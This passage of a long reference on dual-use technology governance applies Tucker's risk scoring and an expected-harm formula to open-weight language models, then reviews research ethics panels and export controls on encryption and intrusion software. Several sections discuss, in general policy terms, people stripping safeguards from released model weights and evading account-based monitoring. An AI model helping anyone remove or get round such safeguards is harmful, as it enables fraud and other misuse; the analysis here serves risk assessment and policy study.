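| Maturity | Medium: on sale, but from few suppliers | Low: already in general circulation |
| Convergence | Medium: chemistry, biology and computing | High: mainly one discipline |
| Rate of advance | Low: fast | Low: fast |
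| Diffusion | Medium: suppliers on several continents | Low: almost any country |

If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, viral synthesis averages 2.25 for risk and 1.8 for governability, which both round to medium. But under Tucker's verbal definition, which is part of the same method, the risk is high because misuse is imminent and could do large-scale harm.

The model averages 2.75 for risk, which is high, and 1.4 for governability, which is low. Under Tucker's scheme, only informal norms would then be available. That seems too pessimistic, and it results from rating the model after its release. The day before release, when the weights are on the developer's own machines, embodiment might score medium, and maturity and diffusion high, for an average governability of 2.4. Publication lowers that to 1.4 within a day. Gene synthesis, by contrast, has been spreading between laboratories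 since 1979, so governments have had decades to notice it.

The scores would also depend on the type of misuse. If the concern is that someone will use a model to help build a virus, the obstacles that Lentzos describes still apply, and the model is only one input to a physical process.

### A formula for software that comes in versions

Tucker treats a technology as a single thing that may become easier to use over time. Software exists in many versions, and a misuser can choose the one that works best. The following formula is this reference's own:

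expected harm = Σᵢ (tᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ)

The sum covers every person or group, i, who might misuse the software. For each of them, t is the chance that they try, s is their chance of success with the best version (original or modified) within their means, and h is the harm if they succeed. Means include money, equipment and skill, so most fraudsters couldn't use a version that needs a room full of processors, but they could use a smaller copy that runs on a laptop.

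A safety test of the version the developer published therefore gives only a minimum for s, because somebody may make a version better suited to misuse. While copies survive, s will fall only if something outside the software changes, such as the intended victims' defences.

Not every misuser needs the skill to alter the software. Suppose 500 people could remove a model's safeguards, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so and posting the result. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Everyone else then only has to download the altered copy. In Tucker's terms, one person's work can raise the ease of misuse from low to high, whereas a biologist who has learned a difficult technique cannot post that skill online.

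Suppose a developer hosts a model on its own machines and the safeguard stops 95 per cent of harmful attempts. Out of 200 attempts, 10 get through. If one in ten of those leads to a fraud that costs the victim £5,000, the expected harm is £5,000. Now suppose the weights become public and one copy with no working safeguard circulates. If all 200 attempts move to that copy, they all get through and the expected harm is £100,000, twenty times as much.

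These figures are illustrative, and the twentyfold increase depends on every misuser finding the copy. If only a tenth of the attempts are made with the copy, all 20 of those succeed, and 9 of the remaining 180 get past the hosted safeguard. The total is then 29, still nearly three times the original number. The increase would be smaller if removing the safeguard also damaged the model's abilities, and larger if people who had never tried before because they feared detection now did.

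### Recall, monitoring and safeguards

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but recalling public weights does not change the risk rating as long as somebody within a misuser's reach has kept a copy. A recall may still slow down people who have not yet heard about the model, and websites can refuse to host altered versions. Both measures reduce the number of people who find a copy, but they cannot undo the release.

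Pathogens also multiply, so they differ less from software than they first appear to. Harris explains in *Dual Use Threats* that counting stored material is a poor control because small seed stocks can later produce large amounts of a biological agent. Unlike copies of a file, which are exact, biological copies change. Lentzos mentions viruses that lost virulence over many generations in culture.

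Monitoring matters because attempts are easy to repeat. If each try has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the hosted safeguard, a person who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of passing it at least once. If the developer closes the account after three tries, the chance is 14 per cent. The real difference could be smaller, because a person may open another account and can learn from failed tries. Once the weights are downloaded, the developer has no account to close. It may know how many people downloaded the model but does not see what they do with it, which also makes t hard to estimate.

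Some safeguards are filters around the model, and others are refusals the model learned in training. A user who runs their own copy of the model can leave the filters out. Trained refusals are copied with the weights, so evaluators have to test altered models to find out how much effort it takes to weaken them. Excluding dangerous material from the training data may last longer than a refusal, though a capable user could add the material back. Copying the model does not weaken safeguards outside it, such as a bank's checks on unusual payments.

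### Marginal risk

Total expected harm may be the wrong quantity for a decision about one release, because some of that harm would happen anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that assessors should estimate marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models or older tools such as search engines. In the formula, marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it.

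If the 200 attempts would otherwise have gone to the hosted model, the stripped copy lets an extra 190 through. If an equally good stripped model was already in circulation, the new one adds none. Tucker's hurdle, that misuse must exceed what existing technologies allow, follows the same reasoning, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turn it into a procedure. The assessor specifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and presents the evidence that open models add to that risk. The assessor then considers how easily people can defend themselves against the additional risk and states the assumptions.

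They compared earlier studies of misuse, covering threats from phishing to bioweapons, with these steps and found most of the studies incomplete. For instance, a study might show that a model gives dangerous information without checking whether a web search would find the same information. They concluded that research at the time was insufficient to determine the marginal risk, which is different from finding that the risk was small. Their conclusion applies to studies published by early 2024 and to the weaker models of that period.

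Assessing only marginal risk can miss harm that accumulates over successive releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before. Each developer can say that its own contribution is minor, but together they have raised expected harm by 63 per cent. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer's restraint would achieve. A government that wants to track the total increase should also compare each release with the level of expected harm at a fixed date.

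### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

The formula so far counts only misusers, but defenders can download the same software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps people cause harm more than it helps others prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. The same factors apply to defenders, but publication must also lead people to work on a solution, an effective solution must exist, and it must reach those who need it at an acceptable cost.

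Computer security experts often favour disclosure because these conditions tend to hold for ordinary software flaws. A researcher reports a flaw, the manufacturer writes a patch, and users install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against borrowing this norm without checking that the conditions also hold in their field. If a model writes persuasive lies, the weakness is in human judgement and institutions, which no manufacturer can patch. Defences may still exist, but they take longer and cost more.

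Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, a volume from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues more generally that attacking is usually easier than defending in both biology and information technology. Shevlane and Dafoe's approach is more useful for a decision about publication because the answer can differ between two uses of one program. For example, a browser company can run an open-weight model that finds flaws in code, fix those flaws and update most of its users automatically. A hospital with an old scanner may have no manufacturer left to write the patch. Disclosure could therefore make the browser safer and the scanner more dangerous. The assessor has to add these two effects together, but the approach doesn't specify how large each one is.

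### Whether information technology is too general to rate

Herbert Lin, who wrote the Academy volume's chapter on information technology, considers the technology too general-purpose to be called dual use. Harris, the volume's editor, disagrees and treats dual use as a helpful concept for comparing nuclear, biological and information technology.

Harris's comparison of the three technologies in *Concluding Observations* supports at least part of Lin's complaint. She ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, biology next and information technology as the hardest. Weapons-grade nuclear material is difficult to make, and she counts only 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants. In biology, a group of exporting countries controls more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Cyber weapons require no special materials, and an estimated 15 billion devices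 were already connected to the internet when she wrote.

Harris tabulates 27 kinds of governance measure, from treaties to codes of conduct. Of these, 25 existed in some form for biology, 22 for nuclear technology (one only partly) and five for information technology. The counts show how much governments and professions have tried, but they are a poor guide to success, since nuclear technology has fewer kinds of measure than biology even though Harris considers it easier to govern.

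Software's low scores may not be due to the software alone. Harris attributes much of the difficulty of controlling it to the absence of choke points, but she also reports that governments, including the American one, were unwilling to give up cyber weapons. None of Tucker's five factors covers this unwillingness, so a technology could score well on all of them and remain uncontrolled because the states that would write the rules want to use it.

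In *Viral Warfare*, Gregory Koblentz and Brian Mazanec (2013) argue for a closer resemblance between software and biology by comparing malicious software with biological weapons. Both are hard to trace to an attacker, attractive to weak states and groups, and unpredictable once released. Both can spread beyond the intended target and come from technologies with many peaceful uses, and states often develop them in secret. Koblentz and Mazanec conclude that efforts to restrain biological weapons offer better lessons for cyber weapons than nuclear deterrence does.

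Lin's objection and this comparison are mostly compatible, because Lin is discussing information technology as a whole, while Koblentz and Mazanec are discussing programs built as weapons. A self-copying worm resembles a contagious disease in ways that a spreadsheet does not. The resemblance is limited, though, because a patch can make millions of machines immune within days, much faster than any vaccination campaign, although machines that nobody updates remain vulnerable.

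Language models are hard to rate because no one can list everything they may be able to do. A model resembles a computer in this respect, so Lin's objection applies to it. But a model is a particular file with a known publisher and release date, so somebody can make a decision about it. The practical answer is to rate the model separately for each serious misuse, as in the table's rating for fraud, and to accept that the list will be incomplete. The Academy's comparison also concerns attacks through computers, which Harris thought could endanger lives only indirectly. Software that flies an armed drone can injure people directly, so her low rating of information technology for physical harm should not be applied to it.

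### Assessing software before it spreads

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely consequences, done early enough to influence decisions about it. David Collingridge described the main obstacle, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

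Tucker's maturity factor is an attempt to find the best time to act, after the risks become clearer but before the technology becomes too hard to control. Moodie would rather accept the uncertainty and act early, when rules can still affect the direction of development. For open-weight models, the best time to act can be very short. Much of the evidence about misuse comes from what people do with a model after release, when the developer can no longer control the copies. Developers can gather some of this evidence first through staged release and restricted access, although a small group of vetted users will not try everything that the public will.

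Riebe applies the dilemma to information technology by moving the assessment into research and design. She combines the study of how technologies pass between civilian and military use with design methods that identify the values of the people affected. Her cases include autonomous weapons and software that gathers public information for computer emergency response teams. A designer of such software can ask at the start whose messages it will collect, who could use it against political opponents, and whether it needs to store names. The plan is still easy to change at that stage, but the designer may be unable to remove a function once thousands of people have copied the software.

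Designers cannot foresee every use, so one assessment is not enough. Tucker describes David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz's proposal for "real-time technology assessment", in which researchers keep revising the risk analysis during development and change course when necessary. This works for software as long as the developer can still change it. Developers can reassess the risk and make changes with each new version, but people who prefer the old version can keep it.

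### The size of the unknowns

Reasoning alone can establish the direction of some effects, but not their size or whether gains to defenders outweigh them. A new version adds to a misuser's options without removing any, so their best option cannot get worse. People who run their own copy also have no account that the developer could close to stop misuse.

Suppose one expert thinks a released model would attract 20 attempts at a certain crime, of which one in a thousand would succeed, while another expects 2,000 attempts and a success rate of one in ten. The first predicts 0.02 successful crimes and the second predicts 200. Their estimates can differ by this factor of ten thousand even if they agree on the formula, Tucker's nine factors and the meaning of marginal risk. To narrow the gap, they would need records of how often people attempt the crime, trials of how much a model improves their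 chances, and tests of what altered copies can do. Even then, the number of attempts would be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what people decide to do after the release.

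## Research review carried over to AI

Tucker's method rates a technology as a whole, but biosecurity reviewers usually look at one project at a time. Several authors want project reviews for AI research too, and a few universities and conferences have tried them. The proposals mostly adapt biologists' lists of dangerous results, while the trials draw more on medical ethics. Some trials have produced figures on whether review changes the research.

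### Seven categories rewritten for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) offer the most literal adaptation in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They adapt each of the seven categories that the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity used for dual-use research of concern (DURC) to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. The first two columns below condense their table, and the third adds verdicts that are not from their paper.

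| Biological category | Version for language models | Does the pair hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Produces persuasive disinformation or deepfakes, or strengthens cyberattacks | Partly: both increase harm, but there is no particular agent that the research alters |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces watermarks, fact-checking and content moderation | Mostly: both weaken an existing defence |
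| Resists treatment or evades detection | Behaves unpredictably or undetectably, and lacks protection against copying | Weakly: unpredictability is mainly an accident risk, and copying is a separate problem |
| Becomes more stable, transmissible or easy to spread | Disguises malicious code, and generates harmful text faster than people can control it | Partly: speed helps harmful text spread, but disguise belongs under detection |
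| Changes which hosts it can infect | Costs so little that more people can misuse it | No: host range concerns the victims, and cost concerns the attackers |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Makes people dependent on AI and erodes their trust in information | Loosely: dependence comes from mass adoption, which no single project causes |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Develops new abilities that lead to new harms, or puts known attacks to new uses | Partly: novelty carries over, but revival has no clear counterpart |

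The pair on immunity works best because a reviewer could apply it to a real proposal. If a laboratory planned to publish a way to strip watermarks from AI-generated text, the reviewer could name the defence at risk and ask the laboratory to warn the watermark's makers before publishing. The pair on host range fails. Cheap access does matter, but it belongs with Tucker's accessibility factor.

The biological categories in the table describe a change that an experiment makes to an organism, while the AI versions describe what language models can do in general, so almost any capable model fits several of them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this and conclude that research on powerful generative AI should count as DURC. But reviewers can't use a category that covers a whole field to decide which projects to read first. In biology, the screen by Sharma and colleagues would flag only about 1 per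 cent of preprints, if their sample was typical.

They anticipate the objection that pathogens occur in nature and AI models do not, and answer that the bird flu viruses in the ferret studies did not exist until scientists made them. That is a fair answer, but those scientists had a stated aim and a planned experiment for reviewers to examine, and the developer of a general-purpose model may have neither.

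Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to prohibit the research. They see much of the label's value as political, because it would show that governments take the technology's effects on society seriously. They recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, watermarks, and rules for dividing responsibility among developers, users and others. They also warn against filtering so much that the models' language becomes sterile. Most of this advice applies to models that already exist. The main part a reviewer could apply to a proposal is their advice to check the training data.

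They also acknowledge problems with DURC in biology. American guidelines asked scientists to consider misuse that was "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage, which is legalistic wording ill-suited to biologists. Weighing benefits would be at least as hard in AI as in biology. They cite an analysis that identified 21 types of harm from language models, but cannot point to a comparable measure of the benefits.

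### From dangerous results to dangerous capabilities

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues consider only models that work with biological data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. They start from the 2024 US policy, which named nine experimental outcomes for DURC and four more for pathogens with pandemic potential. For each outcome, they look for AI capabilities that could bring it about or make it easier to achieve.

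For example, the policy's outcome of changing a pathogen's host range becomes the ability to design genetic changes that would let an animal pathogen infect people. Evading detection becomes the ability to design a sequence that keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles the sequences that screening software checks for. The entries name no pathogens. Pannu and colleagues would test first for the abilities that match the four pandemic outcomes, because a transmissible disease can keep spreading, while a toxin harms only those exposed to it.

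Pannu and colleagues have good reasons for leaving out a list of pathogens. Biologists can now move useful parts from one organism to another, so a dangerous design need not belong to any listed species. A list can also give people false confidence that everything outside it is safe. They still consider lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

Someone still has to turn each entry on their list into a test by choosing a task with a measurable result, setting a threshold in advance and deciding what the developer must do if the model exceeds it. A language model can answer written questions, but a model that takes only genetic sequences as input needs a computational task. Even then, a high score may not mean that the model's designs work. Making and testing a design in a laboratory would show whether it works, but could create the danger the test was meant to prevent. The US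 government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure a similar ability on something harmless.

The derivation is imperfect. Several entries describe fast laboratory screening methods, which produce training data but are not abilities of a model, and according to a note to the table, people can also use these methods without AI. Another entry is forecasting how an epidemic will spread from a pathogen's genome, which health agencies would very much like to do. Pannu and colleagues call their examples illustrative, and they counted only one that scientists had fully achieved and validated by the time of publication, the design of viral variants that escape immunity.

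### Committees, checklists and pre-registration

Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that AI is hard to govern, so researchers should consider dual use early in a project. He favours self-governance by scientists, with checklists and pre-registration, and gives research ethics committees a crucial role. He draws parallels with medical research when discussing the AI-specific review procedures these committees would need.

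A checklist takes little effort and can cover every project, but like the Dutch Quickscan, it relies on researchers to recognise a problem. Pre-registration means recording a research plan before starting work. In medicine, this makes it harder to quietly change the question after seeing the results. An AI laboratory could record which abilities it intends to build and what misuse it has considered, so that a reviewer could later notice if the plan changed. A committee adds people who have less at stake in the project and can ask for changes.

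Existing ethics committees may not be ready to review AI research. *Between academic standards and wild innovation*, by Brenneis, Gehring and Lamadé, finds medical ethics committees poorly prepared for projects that also require expertise in computer science. American committees are also supposed to follow federal rules under which they protect study participants but do not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. A project that trains a model on internet text may have no participants for them to protect.

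German universities have some experience reviewing research for its purpose. Riebe and colleagues count 76 that have adopted a civil clause, a voluntary commitment to avoid military research. Most of these clauses are only declarations, but the Technical University of Darmstadt added a procedure. Its senate adopted the clause in 2012 and agreed in 2014 on how to carry it out.

Researchers at Darmstadt work through eight questions. The first two are whether the research is fundamental and whether its intent is peaceful. Three concern the project's design, including whether it serves a civilian purpose and what kind of military use, if any, is possible. Two concern whether the funder has military ties and whether the researchers might come to depend on the funder. The last is whether military secrecy could delay or prevent publication. If a project raises concern, the ethics committee votes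 on a recommendation and the university administration decides.

The drone navigation program for surveying crops has a peaceful intent and a civilian purpose, and the laboratory could have a civilian funder and publish everything. The questions on design might still prompt a discussion, since nobody can rule out military use. A program that imitates voices would probably pass more easily, even though fraudsters could use it, because nearly all the questions concern the military. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones (2026) makes a related objection to research ethics in general, that focusing on what researchers intend misses the risks that arise when other people reuse their work.

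Riebe and colleagues stress that the questionnaire is meant to support discussion, not to shame researchers, and that civil clauses do not prevent all military-related research. Since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, critics have called for universities to reform or abolish the clauses. Riebe and colleagues give no figures for how many projects reached the Darmstadt committee or changed as a result, so the case shows that a university can set up such a procedure, but not that the procedure reduces risk. Committees that take on this work can use the *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research for committees for ethics* by Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues, which came out of a German research project on dual use.

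### A condition of funding at Stanford

Stanford University tried a stronger incentive, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues report in *ESR* (2021). Its Ethics and Society Review worked with an institute that funds AI research, and the institute released grants only after the researchers had completed the review.

Along with their grant proposal, applicants submitted a statement that described the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explained how their own design followed them. The organisers added this second part because researchers had tended, in early statements, to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, without saying what they would do about it.

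The institute first judged proposals on merit and chose those it wanted to fund. At least two academics then read each proposal, including one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They wrote comments and scored their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. Some researchers received comments and could go ahead, while others had to reply and sometimes revise their plans. The panel could recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute made the final decision.

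In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a reply on all six large grants and on ten (29 per cent) of the small ones. Three projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41, so its influence can only be seen in changes to the projects. The issues it raised most often included dual use, harm to minority groups, who was consulted, and who was represented in the data.

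In the first of three projects that Bernstein and colleagues describe in detail, a team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the team committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present. When the panel asked who would be represented in the data, the team promised to test the tutors with diverse groups of students. The panel also worried that a program rewarded for long-term engagement might focus on the students least likely to drop out, and the team committed to working with experts in educational equity throughout the project.

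The second project was closer to DURC. Its researchers planned to analyse satellite and similar images for environmental purposes, and recognised that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance. They argued that such states could already collect the data to build their own models, which is a claim about marginal risk. The panel replied that this assumed a malicious user would find other data more attractive, and that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it. The panel still did not require a response.

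The third team was developing sensors to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use against staff. After the panel asked for specific protections, the researchers explained how they would secure their data. That did not address how a company might later use the technology, so they also agreed to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project. This may influence other developers, but it would not stop an employer from leaving those features out.

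Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58 per cent thought the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67 per cent of those who had to reply to the panel. (No whole number out of 23 gives 58 per cent, so a slightly different number must have answered that question.) All were willing to go through the process again.

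The survey is weak evidence that the research itself changed. Researchers judged their own projects, nobody had recorded their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of review. The survey also left out the large grants, where the panel had asked for a reply every time. The case studies are more informative because they describe specific commitments. The panel planned to revisit projects each year, but to show that researchers had kept their commitments, it would have to check the finished systems.

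### Review when the paper is finished

Conferences can influence researchers who need no grant, because most want to publish. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. Research funders had long asked about impact too, but Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that funders' wording tends to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

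NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) reports that the conference accepted several papers that year on condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. A conference can delay or refuse a paper, but by the time it reviews one, the authors have usually collected their data and built the system. The ferret studies reached journal reviewers at a similarly late stage.

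Nishi and colleagues investigated whether ethics review changes research when the authors submit it again elsewhere. They used another major conference, ICLR, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics. Authors had withdrawn 1,857 of these or had them rejected. The team searched for later versions, read the likely matches and confirmed 446. It then compared the part of each paper that had caused concern with the same part of the new version:

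- In 217 papers, the team saw no change related to the concern.
- In 153, the authors mainly changed how they described the work, for instance by adding a paragraph on its limitations.
- In 76, or 17 per cent, they changed their methods or procedures. Some added safety tests or removed information that identified people, and others changed who could have the data.

The 17 per cent figure could underestimate the flags' influence. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that the sample would not include authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. They also searched for later versions partly by similarity of title and abstract, so they were more likely to miss thoroughly redesigned projects. But the figure could also be too high, because authors may have made some of the 76 changes for other reasons. Comparing these papers with unflagged ones would help show how often methods change anyway.

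The flags covered fairness, privacy and consent as well as misuse, so the result isn't a success rate for dual-use review. Nishi and colleagues studied 25 cases more closely, and only four flags in them concerned harmful applications. They chose those cases for variety, so four in 25 is not an estimate of the overall share.

The closer reading suggests why changes were rare. Usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. Authors sometimes made concessions while that reviewer could still alter the paper's score, then dropped them from the next version. The next conference would have different reviewers, who might never hear about the problem. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, and that conferences hold a first ethics review before the full paper. Only three of the 25 authors they approached agreed to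 an interview, so their motives remain uncertain.

### A model without a planned experiment

Stanford's panel and an American biosecurity board both begin with a proposal. A biologist usually names an organism in the proposal and describes what the experiment will do to it. The developer of a general-purpose language model may plan only to make it better at many kinds of task, which users will choose later, so reviewers have no obvious equivalent to asking whether a project uses Ebola virus.

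A private developer does not have to apply to anyone either. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that DURC policies depend on government funding, while companies pay for most of the leading generative models. These companies may have no review board, and strict rules in one country might have little effect on a developer in another. The 2026 American ban would not usually cover model-building even if the government had paid for the work.

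Capability lists help a reviewer assess a model when there is no planned experiment to review. The reviewer asks what the model is likely to be able to do, without having to predict every use or name every pathogen. This works best when the developer is trying to build one of the listed abilities. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EVEScape, a model built to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity. A reviewer could recognise the concern from the project's aim before anyone trained the model.

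Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing a model if it can reasonably be expected to have a capability of concern or if it will be trained on sensitive biological data. They grade the data from 0 to 4, and any grade above 0 triggers a review. The data are easier to judge than the capability because developers know which files they intend to use. Most biological models pose no substantial risk, and the two triggers together should lead to review of only a small share of all biological models.

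Suppose a university group wants to build a model that predicts immune escape, to help it design better vaccines. Reviewers would first judge the risk by considering how much harm this ability could cause, how many pathogens it might cover, whether the model is likely to surpass existing ones, and how openly the group plans to release it. They would then ask how soon the work could improve public health and whether a less dangerous method would bring the same benefit. The group might have to change its plans before reviewers concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

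One common precaution is to leave viral sequences out of the training data. This has made some general biological models worse at tasks relevant to misuse while preserving most of their usefulness. However, someone with the weights can train the model further on the missing data. Excluding viral sequences would also defeat the purpose of the vaccine group's project. Vetted access would make more sense for that group, perhaps with an advance commitment to keep the weights private if tests show that the model works on viruses it was not trained on. In an extreme case, the reviewers could advise the group not to build the model.

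Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5 per cent had any safeguards against misuse, so there is room for such a process. Many of the developers are academics, who answer to universities and funders and often lack the money to add safeguards later. But the proposal has no scoring system yet, and no trial has shown that it reduces risk. It would be voluntary at first and rely on lead researchers to report their own projects, which they might avoid if they expected to lose funding. It would also need reviewers who understand AI, biosecurity and national security, and few people know all three.

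Even within biology, the method becomes less certain as models become more general. A foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, may not be designed for any single ability. Hanke and colleagues would still have its developer check the list and consider how easily someone could adapt the model for harm. They do not propose the same early review for general-purpose AI, where unintended abilities emerge, such as suggesting ideas for bioweapons.

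The approach is even harder to apply to general coding ability. Suppose a company proposes to train a model that is better at finding and fixing faults in software. Attackers also need to find faults, so a reviewer can foresee a dangerous use before training starts. But the same is true of every other good coding model, and a list that flags them all doesn't help reviewers choose between projects. A narrower entry, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, would exclude weaker models. However, reviewers can't tell from a proposal whether the new model will reach that level, so someone has to train it and test it.

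Filtering the training data does not help much either. A protein model can do useful work without having seen viral sequences, but a coding model learns from ordinary programs and their fixes, and a fix for a security flaw often reveals the flaw. Removing all such fixes would probably make the model worse at protecting software too.

Testers can still use a capability list to decide what to look for in a finished coding model, and the company can decide beforehand which results would stop a release. This differs from the review biologists use, because the model and its dangerous ability may already exist when the reviewers first see the evidence. It is also unclear who could make the company act on the reviewers' advice. Hanke and colleagues suggest that commercial developers of biological models set up ethics boards, but recognise that a company might put its business interests ahead of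 a delay. Stanford's institute could withhold a grant until the panel was satisfied, whereas a company's own board can stop a project only if the company has given it that power.

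## Three attempts to control the spread of software

A government can restrict a company's software even if the company has no review board. It usually does this by requiring an export licence, a permit that a seller needs before sending a controlled item abroad. Licences suit pathogens and laboratory equipment reasonably well because these have to be physically shipped through customs. Software can be emailed abroad, but the United States and its allies have still tried to require export licences for encryption programs, tools for breaking into computers and, most recently, the weights of advanced AI models.

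### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, mainly armed forces needed it, and the US restricted trade in it, as Riebe and colleagues recount. In the 1990s, shops that took card numbers over the web needed encryption too. American officials wanted to let companies sell such products abroad without losing the ability to read foreign messages.

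Their main technical limit was the length of the key. A key of n bits is one of 2ⁿ possible numbers, and someone who doesn't have it can try them all. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. A computer that tests a million keys a second would get through them in 13 days, and a spy agency with better machines would need far less time. Trying every 56-bit key would take the same computer about 2,300 years, and no practical number of such computers could try every 128-bit key. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used keys of about 40 bits, while American customers could have 128-bit keys. The exported software therefore protected foreign buyers from casual snooping, but a government could break its encryption.

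Officials can check the length of an encryption key in minutes, which makes it a convenient threshold for restrictions. But each time computers double in speed, a key loses the equivalent of one bit of protection. Criminals may be able to break a key that only spy agencies could break a few years earlier. The US repeatedly adjusted the threshold and exempted mass-market products from the restrictions.

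Officials also proposed key escrow, under which a product could use a strong key if somebody kept a copy for law enforcement. This would have allowed strong encryption without ending wiretaps. However, a store of keys is an obvious target for thieves, and foreign companies had little reason to buy a product that the US government could unlock. Anyone determined to hide from the police could use a program without escrow. Civil rights activists and software developers fought the plan in what are now known as the crypto wars, and some developers deliberately undermined the export rules. Copies of PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free program for encrypting email, circulated abroad soon after its release in 1991. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had broken export law for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996.

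In January 2000 the US dropped most key-length limits on retail encryption products, which companies could then export to nearly every country after a technical review. It is hard to tell how much leaked copies contributed to this decision. American companies were also losing sales to foreign rivals, and weak encryption left ordinary users open to theft, so the government might have dropped the limits even if PGP had never left the country. Encryption is also an unusual dual-use technology because most of its users are protecting themselves. Its spread did a lot of good, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if a tool that mainly helps attackers spread.

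### The exemption for published software

Export laws in many countries exempt software in the public domain. Under these laws, the term covers software that its publisher has made available without restricting how people pass it on, even if the publisher keeps the copyright. Most open-source code therefore qualifies. The EU exempts such software in its General Software Note and published information in its General Technology Note.

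The exemption exists for good reasons. Requiring a licence for something that any foreigner can download would burden honest exporters without stopping anyone else. Researchers also need to publish without government permission, and in free countries a licence for publication would look like censorship.

As with the drone navigation program, a program's legal status can depend on how its owner distributes it rather than on what it does. If a company downloads a published program, adds private improvements and sells the result abroad, the improved version is not in the public domain and may need a licence. Requiring a licence for the sale but not for publication is backwards in terms of risk, because publication makes a program available to anyone who might misuse it, not just to one buyer.

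Companies seldom give away a product they have spent millions on just to avoid paperwork, so the exemption used to cover mostly academic work and hobby projects. Commercial interest is a weaker safeguard when companies publish expensive products for business reasons, as several AI developers do.

### Tools for breaking into computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-binding agreement among states, dating from the mid-1990s, on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Each state has to put the agreed lists into its own law. In 2013 the members added intrusion software to the lists, meaning software that gets past a computer's defences and extracts data from it.

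The control covers the systems, equipment and technology that people use to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A typical spyware product has one part on the victim's phone and another on the buyer's computer, which an officer uses to choose targets and read their messages. The seller needs a licence to export the second part. This distinction is sensible because otherwise anyone who took an infected laptop across a border might be exporting without a licence.

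Security companies still objected that the definition was fuzzy and could put research on defensive tools at risk. For example, a researcher in Berlin who finds a flaw in a router made in Taiwan may send the manufacturer code that exploits the flaw, with an explanation of how to build the code, to show that the flaw is real. A company that supplies a secret police force may send its client something very similar. If both need a licence, the router's owners remain exposed while an official considers the researcher's application.

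The Wassenaar members responded with exceptions and amendments. Riebe and colleagues list exceptions for debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which programmers use to take software apart, for software that enforces copyright, and for software that owners install to track or recover their own equipment. The members had adjusted the control by 2016, and in December 2017 they also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The 2017 exemptions helped researchers but made it harder to check whether the control covers an export, because officials can count the bits in an encryption key but must largely rely on the exporter's word for the purpose of an exchange.

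The EU adopted the control in 2014 and applied it from 2015, requiring an individual licence for each export. Governments must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression. According to Riebe and colleagues, governments have applied this test inconsistently, and the rules have left loopholes for companies that sell surveillance as a service.

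The best-known failure involved the German spyware FinFisher. Riebe and colleagues, who draw on the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, report that the Turkish government used it in 2016 and 2017 although Germany had never approved its export. However, the FinFisher companies later became insolvent, and in 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers with selling spyware abroad without the required licence.

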